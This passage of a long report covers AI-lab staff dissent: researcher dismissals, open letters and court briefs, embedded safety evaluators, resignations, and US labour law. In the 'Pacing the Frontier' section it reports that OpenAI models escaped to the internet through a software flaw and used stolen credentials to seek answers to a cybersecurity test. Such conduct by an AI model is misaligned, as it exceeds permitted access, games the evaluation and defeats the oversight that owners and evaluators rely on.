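Office politics is another possible motive for Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Aschenbrenner appeared not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Whistleblower law does not protect employees from being fired for taking sides in a leadership dispute.

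The precedent helps the three researchers' case because OpenAI had accused another outspoken safety researcher of sharing too much with outsiders. But it also weakens their claim that the rules changed suddenly in September 2026, because staff had known for two years that sharing a document with outside researchers could get them fired.

### Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020 Google told her to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied with conditions for complying, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. She also emailed an internal group to criticise how Google treated women and minorities.

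In early December Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It said her email to the group was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that she had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research.

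Evidence about past practice was unusually good in Gebru's case. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If that was typical, Google held Gebru to a stricter standard. But Google could still argue that it parted with her over her ultimatum and her email, regardless of how it had handled the paper.

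Two months later, in February 2021, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, saying that she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Workers who suspect retaliation often need internal documents to prove it, but collecting them can give the employer a lawful reason to fire them.

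### Rules for consulting outside experts

The three researchers argue that the people closest to the risks can't manage them without outside help. Specialists at METR or Redwood have studied models from several companies and don't depend on OpenAI for promotion. But a company has good reasons to guard the design of its models, and safety can be one of them. After The Information's story, Pachocki worried about an industry-wide race to build models that nobody could monitor, and a leak of such a model's design could help start one.

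Clearer rules would have helped in some parts of the 2026 case more than others:

| Possible rule | Korbak | Balesni | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written authorisation for each outside contact | Would have settled whether he could use Signal | Would have settled what he could tell Greenblatt | No effect |
| A list of approved outside recipients | Would have covered METR and its contractors | Might have covered Greenblatt's METR work but not the proposal | No effect |
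| A list of subjects staff may not share | Little effect unless the logs revealed model designs | Would have shown how much detail the proposal could contain | No effect |
| A channel that keeps messages | Would have left a record to check | Would have left a record to check | No effect |
| Written reasons and an independent review before dismissal | Could have answered a specific allegation | Could have produced his authorisation | Could have produced her request to remove the access |

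Written authorisation takes little effort, but a manager can refuse it or take a month to answer an urgent question. The permission would have to specify a subject and a channel as well as a person, because Greenblatt had several roles at once.

OpenAI now uses a list of approved people for the outside assessors it announced on 16 November, restricting both which employees may speak and who may listen. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the list contacts assessors from Apollo Research, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Formal conversations must be on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

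These rules would probably have protected Korbak, whom OpenAI had chosen to work with METR. They do little for an employee who has bad news but wasn't chosen by management, because the company would learn that she had approached the assessors. Even if she gets to speak, Apollo can't publish what she says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

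Anthropic's agreement with METR restricts what staff can share rather than who can share it. Staff should share information with METR's embedded evaluators, except in certain categories such as model architectures. This is better for employees whom management would not have picked, but it excludes the subject that worried Balesni most. A narrower exception could let staff disclose how much of a model's reasoning a new design hides, but not how the design works.

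A channel that keeps messages would protect innocent staff, but if the company can read the messages, it can see who is complaining. An outside law firm could hold the messages and open them only in a dispute.

An independent review before dismissal would have helped all three researchers, and it is the only rule in the table that would have helped Wang. Companies resist putting reasons in writing because the document can become evidence against them, but British employers do it. Under the code of practice from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, they should set out an allegation in writing and hear the worker's answer before dismissing her. Where the code applies, a tribunal can raise compensation by up to 25 per cent if the employer unreasonably ignored it. A company that suspects a leak could suspend the person's access on the first day and still hold a hearing in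 the second week.

### The effect on colleagues

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Pamela Mishkin, the former OpenAI employee behind the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, also thought the dismissals would discourage dissent.

This is weak evidence, because it comes from the dismissed researchers and a campaigner, and no current employee is publicly known to have confirmed it. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's staff had not commented on the dismissals. They may be frightened, but they may also know something about the case that they cannot repeat, or may not want to discuss former colleagues in public.

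There are still good reasons to expect some effect. An employee who knows that OpenAI fired three people for mishandling information, but not what information or how, can't tell which of her own conversations are safe, and the easiest response is to stop having them. Even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for the dismissals, this effect would last until the company explained what it counted as mishandling.

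Wang worries that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". The new assessors may struggle to detect this, since an employee who keeps quiet out of fear looks much like one with nothing to report.

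## Joint letters and court briefs on regulation, military use and pace

An employee too afraid to talk to an auditor may still sign a joint letter, because signing doesn't require her to reveal anything confidential and a company would find it much harder to dismiss 300 researchers than three. Since 2018, staff at AI companies have used letters and court briefs to oppose military contracts, support legislation and ask the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown.

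### Who receives a statement and where management stands

The effect of a joint statement depends first on who can grant its request. Management can turn down a contract immediately, and staff can back up a letter to management by refusing the work or threatening to leave. They don't have that leverage over a governor or a president, so they mainly offer governments evidence. If the people who build the models write that safety tests are practical, their employers will find it harder to tell legislators the opposite.

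An amicus brief is a document that someone outside a lawsuit files to give the judge facts or arguments. Judges don't count signatures, so a brief from a dozen well-informed people can be as useful as one from a thousand. But because the filers are not parties to the case, they cannot demand a remedy or appeal, and the judge is free to ignore the brief.

The significance of the signatures depends partly on management's position. Signing carries some risk when the company opposes the request, so even a short list of names is evidence of conviction. If the company endorses the request, there is almost no risk and senior people sign too, which impresses officials but shows little about whether staff would defy their employer. Often the company rejects the request but tolerates the signatures.

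| Statement | Addressed to | Management's position | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | Google's chief executive | Opposed at first, then gave way | About 3,000, later more than 4,000 |
| SB 1047 statement, September 2024 | California's governor | OpenAI opposed the bill; Anthropic leaned towards it | About 120 |
| Brief in *Musk v. OpenAI*, April 2025 | A federal court | OpenAI opposed | 12 former employees |
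| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Tolerated the letter; both companies later made deals | More than 200, later almost 1,000 |
| Brief supporting Anthropic, March 2026 | A federal court | Tolerated | More than 30 |
| Letter on classified work, April 2026 | Google's chief executive | Rejected the request | More than 560, later more than 600 |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed | 1,134 on the first day |

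Organisers also have to make sure signatories work where they claim to. The Maven letter circulated inside Google, which kept most outsiders from signing. Lawyers vouch for the people behind a court brief and can face sanctions if they mislead the judge. When a public website lists names, colleagues can spot an impostor, but readers have to trust the organisers about anonymous signatures.

### California's SB 1047

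California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down. On 9 September 2024, while the bill was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta endorsed it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their statement that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

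The best-known signatories were Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems before moving to Anthropic. Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, also signed. The personal risk of signing varied considerably. Keele's boss, Elon Musk, had backed the bill, and Anthropic had told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A current OpenAI employee who signed was contradicting her employer, which argued that the bill would slow innovation.

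The staff were qualified to say that the tests were feasible, but this answered only part of the case against the bill. Feasible tests can still slow a company down. Other opponents, including Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor and the US Chamber of Commerce, worried about the bill's effect on California's economy, on which AI researchers have no special expertise.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) but said that supporters would keep working on legislation. A narrower law, SB 53, followed a year later.

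The statement failed in its immediate aim. It is harder to say whether it helped SB 53, because unions, actors, academics and youth groups had also campaigned for the earlier bill. At most, staff can fairly claim that they made it difficult to describe the bill as something only outsiders wanted.

### Nonprofit control of OpenAI

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief in a lawsuit by Musk, one of the company's founders, opposing OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit parent's control of the business. The former employees, who had worked there at various times between 2018 and 2024, argued that this control was essential to the company's mission and that removing it would betray the people who had joined because of it. Their lawyer was Lawrence Lessig, who also represented the "Right to Warn" group. Four of the 12 (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright) had signed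 the "Right to Warn" letter by name.

The brief was useful because the former staff could describe from experience what managers told recruits after Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. Musk could argue about what the company had promised its founders and donors, but he had no direct knowledge of those later conversations. A company that spends years telling applicants that a nonprofit board will restrain it has trouble arguing later that the board's control was unimportant.

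OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would continue to exist, which was true but didn't address the signatories' concern about the nonprofit's power. On 23 April a second group appealed in an open letter to the officials who could block the plan. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than 30 experts among the signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees.

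OpenAI changed course on 5 May and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors and held a stake of about 26 per cent.

The signatories therefore got much of what they wanted, though some critics doubt that a board with largely the same members will restrain the business. The attorneys general probably deserve most of the credit, because they had legal authority over the nonprofit's assets and OpenAI needed their cooperation. More than 50 California organisations were also pressing the same case, but the former staff gave the officials first-hand testimony, which the other groups couldn't provide, about how OpenAI had used its structure to win people's trust.

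### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In April 2018, Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and to adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. The signatories included senior engineers. Google first defended the work as non-offensive, since the software only flagged images for people to review.

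The count passed 4,000, about 5 per cent of the workforce, and around a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Google's head of cloud computing told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In October Google did not bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

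This is still the clearest case of AI staff changing the decision of an employer that disagreed with them, but conditions favoured the staff. Google valued the contract at only about $9 million, which it could afford to give up to keep its engineers, although internal emails suggested that the business might grow to $250 million a year. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, so the programme continued without Google.

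Google removed the list of forbidden applications in February 2025. Its executives explained that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. Google needed no employee vote or outside approval because the pledge was its own policy. Of the two concessions the protest had won, Google honoured the decision about one contract but kept the general promise for less than seven years.

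### "We Will Not Be Divided"

By February 2026 the argument over military use had moved to general-purpose models, and the Pentagon was pressing several companies. It wanted permission for every lawful use, but Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported on 27 February that the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

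Staff at those two companies published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget quotes its request that the companies' leaders "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses. In a passage reproduced by Reece (2026), the signatories accused the Pentagon of making each company afraid that the other would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

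Suppose Google and OpenAI would both prefer to refuse a military demand, but each expects the other to accept. Refusing alone would lose a company the business and perhaps anger the government, and the military would still get what it wants. Both companies therefore accept, even though each would have refused if it had been sure the other would too. A public letter can help because it shows everyone at once that staff at both companies object.

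But employees could reveal only their own views. Google's managers needed to know what OpenAI's managers would do, and a letter from OpenAI's engineers is weak evidence of that unless the engineers can make their company do what the letter asks.

The Decoder gave early figures of 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand. Signatories could withhold their names from the public, and the organisers said they checked everyone's employment. Separately, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. They wanted the same two limits to apply to Gemini, Google's family of models.

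The companies did not act together. On 27 February the government moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits. Critics replied that it permitted any lawful use and that the law allows much surveillance. Within days OpenAI added wording against deliberately spying on Americans.

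That amendment is the strongest evidence that the protest had some effect, since Altman conceded that the company had rushed the deal. Customers and commentators were also complaining, so staff can't take sole credit. Their main request, that both companies refuse, failed within a day.

### The staff brief in Anthropic's lawsuit

Anthropic sued over the designation in March. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in its support. Dean was among them, so Google probably didn't seriously object to the filing.

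They argued that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else if it disliked Anthropic's terms, and that punishing the company would discourage everyone in the field from talking openly about the risks of their systems. They also defended the two limits on technical grounds. They wrote that developers' restrictions on their own models are an important safeguard until the law regulates these uses.

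The brief was persuasive partly because the signatories worked for companies that stood to gain if Anthropic lost its government business. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had made the judge's main argument itself, so the ruling would probably have been the same without the brief. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel order while it considered a separate challenge.

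### Google's classified work

Google staff tried again in April, when the company was close to a deal to put Gemini on the military's classified networks. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported more than 560 signatories to a letter to Pichai, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. The total later passed 600.

In February the signatories had asked for two limits. This time they asked Google to refuse classified work altogether, because harmful uses could occur without employees' knowledge. A contract may forbid mass surveillance, but Google cannot monitor a classified system as it monitors its ordinary customers, so the staff see little value in such a limit. If an analyst used Gemini to compile files on thousands of citizens, Google's engineers would not see the requests, and anyone who did could not lawfully tell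 them.

The argument's weakness is that it would also rule out harmless classified work, such as translating documents or planning deliveries. Someone who accepts that democracies need capable armed forces might prefer a contract that lets cleared inspectors audit how the military uses the model.

The Information reported within days that Google had signed an agreement allowing any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly included language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

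Several things had changed since 2018. The 600 signatories were about 0.3 per cent of the roughly 190,000 people at Google's parent company, although they made up a larger share of the AI staff whose work was at issue. They could no longer cite a published pledge against weapons. The government had also just tried to shut Anthropic out of military supply chains for refusing similar terms. Giving up a small contract to keep some engineers happy is much easier than risking that kind of exclusion. Some DeepMind staff in London turned to unionising the following month.

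### "Pacing the Frontier"

According to Nolan, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. They exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then used stolen credentials, apparently looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI later said it had deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it.

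"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but did not mention it. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that AI systems could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the world has no good way to slow down together.

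In an open letter, frontier lab employees made a single request, that the US government back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). A technical tool might be a way to verify from outside whether a data centre is training a large model, and a governance tool might be a treaty, or an agency that decides when to use such checks.

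CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* names two nonprofits that supported the effort, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Encode had sponsored both of California's AI safety bills.

#### Who signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the launch-day list with 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. They included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison reports that the total had reached 1,324 by early August.

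Senior people were unusually prominent. Besides Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the list included OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Financial Express also lists DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Further down are recruiters, salespeople and a content producer, so the total is not a count of AI researchers.

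Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called the "Right to Warn" signatories' demand a serious error, signed this time, as did Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, who had been on the other side of that argument. Their disagreement about leaking did not stop them from jointly asking the government to prepare.

Most signatories could be identified from their names and employers. Readers had to rely on the organisers for the quarter who were anonymous. The organisers knew who some of the pseudonymous signatories were. The OpenAI employee known online as "roon", for example, said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers thought his pseudonym would be "cooler".

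By the end of the first day, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google's AI operations, according to a count based on LinkedIn's staff numbers. LinkedIn's figures are rough, but the differences are large. Anthropic's rate may be higher because its chief executive signed, or because it attracts people who worry about AI. Many of the Anthropic employees who had not signed may not have seen the statement by then.

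#### The response

Meta's leadership was much less friendly to the statement than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed it, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, which is why the signatories asked for an international effort. It isn't an argument against developing ways to check whether China was keeping its side of a deal. Other critics suspected that large companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Some rules could do that, but many of the signatories were ordinary employees with little to gain from it.

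Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, thought the statement too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from models hacking other companies to the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the organisers were right to choose it, because fewer people would have signed a more explicit statement.

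Congressman Ted Lieu connected the statement to a proposed bill for an AI kill switch. In September, a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to act on AI safety, describing recent events as "warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). It is hard to tell how much the staff letter influenced Congress, because a break-in by an escaped model would have alarmed members anyway.

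### Promises of outside evaluation

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow AI progress. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

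An embedded evaluator can look for problems that the company did not think to mention. With access to internal discussions, for example, the evaluator might notice that a team has stopped running a test and ask why. An outside tester usually receives a finished model and has a few weeks to examine it.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR staff had received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

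| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Most internal tools and systems | Resources selected for each assessment; no internal Slack |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed questions, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
| Publication | No company veto; redactions in categories fixed in advance | Varies; Apollo will publish two reports, while Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

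Anthropic has largely kept its promise. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive, but can't reveal what they cover. On 5 November, METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development. According to NPR, the findings alarmed some people in the field and prompted calls for regulation.

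Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, and concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot remove its examiners, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation and may soften its criticism to stay there, perhaps without noticing. METR published a troubling report within three weeks, which suggests that it hasn't done so yet.

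OpenAI has delivered much less than Altman promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a useful project: six people will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own safety controls. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire's work closer to consulting than to public oversight.

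thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour that would analyse incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Mikita Balesni recalled that during his last week at OpenAI, he heard outside auditors haggle with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer.

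OpenAI says no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a reasonable defence of starting small, but it would be more convincing if the company had given a date for the access Altman described.

Employees can claim only limited credit for either programme. The July signatories did not ask for embedded evaluators, and Amodei had his own reasons to want them. In June he had called for mandatory third-party testing of powerful models and for an agency that could block dangerous ones, according to The Decoder. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's pledge, the Hugging Face attack and the White House accord. California also sued OpenAI shortly before the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents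 showing a loss of control.

### What executive support is worth

Staff who organised "Pacing the Frontier" can point out that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in 2026 both the company and its chief scientist asked Washington to prepare for slowing AI down. If executives had refused to sign, officials could have dismissed the statement as the view of a worried minority. The executives' support also made signing safe for junior staff, and it gave critics a public position to quote the next time the executives' companies lobbied against oversight.

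SB 1047 would have placed duties on OpenAI, but the 2026 statement places none on any company. OpenAI may have supported the statement because it required nothing of OpenAI, without having changed its mind about regulation.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories answer that a company that stops alone hands the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic had already acted on that reasoning. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's decision that its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models would no longer apply where a competitor had released one first.

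Competition is a good reason not to stop alone, but a company can do other things before a treaty exists. It could promise to slow down if named rivals verifiably did the same, which would not hold it back if they refused. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI included such a promise when it endorsed the statement in July. A company can also let outsiders inspect its work on its own initiative, as Anthropic did in October. It is therefore fair to ask the government to act first on the pace of training, but that is not a good reason for secrecy.

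It is also harder to tell whether the July request has been met. Its signatories set no deadline or budget and named no agency to do the work. That made it easier for executives to sign, but officials could hold a few international meetings and claim to have done what 1,300 employees asked. By contrast, Altman's promise of employee-like access was specific enough that, within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Von Arx could point out that the assessors had no access to Slack.

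## Resigning in public, staying to organise, and forming a union

Employees who sign a joint letter stay in their jobs, but their employer can ignore them. Those who want to push harder can resign and say why, or stay and organise their colleagues to refuse work together. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reported in November 2026 that the latest argument over which does more good had not settled the question, but had put him in touch with organisers on both sides.

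### The case for resigning

The argument for resigning rests mainly on two premises. The first is that a resignation informs the public more credibly than a signature does, because the researcher gives up a high salary and unvested shares. The second is that it withdraws scarce labour from a company she thinks is doing harm, and may prompt colleagues to follow.

Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 supports the first premise better than the second. He and Ilya Sutskever had led the team working on how to control future AI systems. In posts quoted in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, Leike said he had long disagreed with the company's leadership over its priorities, until they "finally reached a breaking point", and that much more of its effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models. Outsiders therefore learned that a leader of this work believed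 it was being neglected.

Leike's resignation achieved less as a withdrawal of labour. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over his work. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Schulman followed him there in August. Anthropic also builds frontier models, so the industry lost neither of them, although the move may still have helped if Anthropic was the more careful company.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had a much larger visible effect. Fortune (2026) noted that most earlier rebukes of this kind had targeted OpenAI. Two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon added their own warnings. According to The Irish Times, AI workers urged their top executives to pause development. Within the week, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, Amodei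 published his essay on pacing AI, and senators as politically far apart as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations.

Coxon was probably more the trigger for much of this than the underlying cause. Staff at several companies had been meeting since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and Coxon said that such incidents had increased his own fears.

Departures earlier that year suggest that timing matters a great deal. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February, some with public farewells. One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who posted a two-page letter with footnotes. None of the companies is known to have changed its plans in response. In September, by contrast, the public already had a break-in to worry about, and Coxon was an insider who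 would explain why.

Some people resign without expecting to change anything. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online appeal for staff to quit, warned readers that their consciences would not forgive them for staying. Someone who thinks her work is wrong has a reason to stop even if the company replaces her the next day.

The main objection to resigning in protest is that the people most worried about safety are the ones who leave. Suppose five members of a 20-person safety team would refuse to approve a rushed launch. If all five resign, the public hears five warnings, but the next rushed launch may go ahead unopposed.

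### The case for staying

An employee who stays still sees what the company is doing and may be able to change a decision before it is final. She can also act with colleagues, which is much harder from outside. Unlike a resignation, which can make news only once, staying lets a group make new demands every month.

The advantages of staying are easy to overestimate. A safety researcher who persuades her manager to run one more test has done some good, but she also makes the company's products easier to sell and lends the company her reputation. She may also have $2 million in unvested shares, which would give her a strong financial motive to believe that her influence is about to grow. She can partly guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave and telling a friend who will hold her to it.

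Staying also gives her more leverage if she is willing to quit. Alexander points out that she can threaten to leave unless she gets what she wants, and he suggests asking the nonprofit Psst for advice before doing so. He thinks researchers should act soon whichever course they choose, because self-improving AI could start making them obsolete as early as 2027.

Sofia Liguori stayed at Google DeepMind to organise before resigning publicly. She joined the London company in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* recounts that she considered leaving over the company's military ties, but a departing colleague put her in touch with staff organising a union. She stayed another year, helped arrange a demonstration outside the office, and used sick leave and holiday to stop working after Google announced its classified Pentagon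 contract in April 2026. She resigned in October and said afterwards, "We should have gone on strike this year."

Staying first and then resigning, as she did, seems better than either course alone. By staying, she gained allies and a detailed knowledge of the dispute, and she could still resign in protest when she concluded that petitions were not enough. This approach would suit a researcher with colleagues ready to act, but someone with a well-known name and no allies may do more good by leaving at once.

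### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. She addressed people who were wondering whether to follow him and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

The Coalition began as an unofficial side project among AI researchers. It aims to create stronger safeguards and to help workers collectively hold a company to its safety commitments. According to Alexander, by November it was supporting employees interested in organising and was investigating what other forms an organisation might take. It is not a recognised union, so no company has to bargain with it.

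A group like this can help employees coordinate. Ten researchers may each be willing to threaten to leave if the other nine do the same, but none will speak first without knowing that the others exist. A trusted outsider can quietly find them and bring them together. Mishkin is well placed to do this because OpenAI can no longer fire her. It is unclear how many current employees would act if the Coalition asked them to, and that number will matter more to an employer than how many sympathise with the Coalition's aims.

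### What American law protects

Alexander argues that staff could use American labour law without forming a traditional union. Section 7 of the *National Labor Relations Act* of 1935 protects concerted activity, meaning workers acting together over their working conditions. Dana, the hypothetical engineer whose company shortened its biological-weapons tests, can use this protection only if she meets several conditions.

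First, she must act with or on behalf of at least one other worker, so complaining only for herself is not enough. Writing to management with a colleague, or trying to persuade colleagues to join her, is normally concerted activity. The workers do not need a union, a name for their group or a formal demand. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven workers without a union walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, and the Supreme Court held that the company could not fire them for it.

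Second, their aim must have something to do with their interests as employees. The Supreme Court read this requirement broadly in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), which protected workers who distributed a newsletter about labour legislation and the minimum wage, but it said the connection could become too weak. The National Labor Relations Board found it too weak in a 2004 case about two nurses who had called a state hotline because a care home was dangerously hot. The Board held that section 7 did not protect the nurses because they were worried about the residents. Dana has the same difficulty if she is worried only about the public.

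Third, she must choose her methods carefully. The act does not protect her if she leaks trade secrets, and it may not protect an attack on the company's products. In 1953, the Supreme Court allowed a television station to dismiss technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets that criticised its programmes without mentioning their contract dispute. If Dana and her colleagues criticise a model in public, they should therefore explain how the criticism relates to their dispute at work.

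Finally, Dana must not be a supervisor. The act excludes anyone who uses independent judgement to assign work, discipline staff or direct them responsibly, among other powers, and the courts also exclude managers who set company policy. Her job title does not decide this, so a "member of technical staff" who assigns experiments to four juniors may be a supervisor, and a famous researcher may not be one if she manages nobody. This is a problem for Alexander's plan, because many of the people an AI company would find hardest to replace lead teams, and the company could dismiss them for joining.

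An informal group that meets these conditions is protected from retaliation, but the company can refuse to talk to it. A certified union can require the company to bargain in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions, though the company doesn't have to agree to anything. Certification takes a majority of the votes cast in a secret ballot, so in a unit of 1,000 people where 400 vote, 201 votes are enough. Alexander mistakenly says it takes a majority of all workers.

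He also suggests that staff who dislike the word "union" could call themselves a research council. Whatever its name, an employee group that deals with its employer about working conditions usually counts as a "labor organization" under the act and has to obey the act's restrictions on pressuring other companies. If management created or funded the council, management could be violating a separate ban on company-controlled unions.

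#### What a strike would risk

Since 1938, the Supreme Court has allowed companies to hire permanent replacements for staff who strike over pay or conditions. The strikers remain employees and are entitled to return as suitable jobs become vacant, unless they have found equivalent work elsewhere, so Alexander's description of companies replacing strikers and then firing them because their jobs are filled isn't quite right. If staff strike because the company broke labour law, for instance by firing an organiser, it must take them back even if that means dismissing their replacements.

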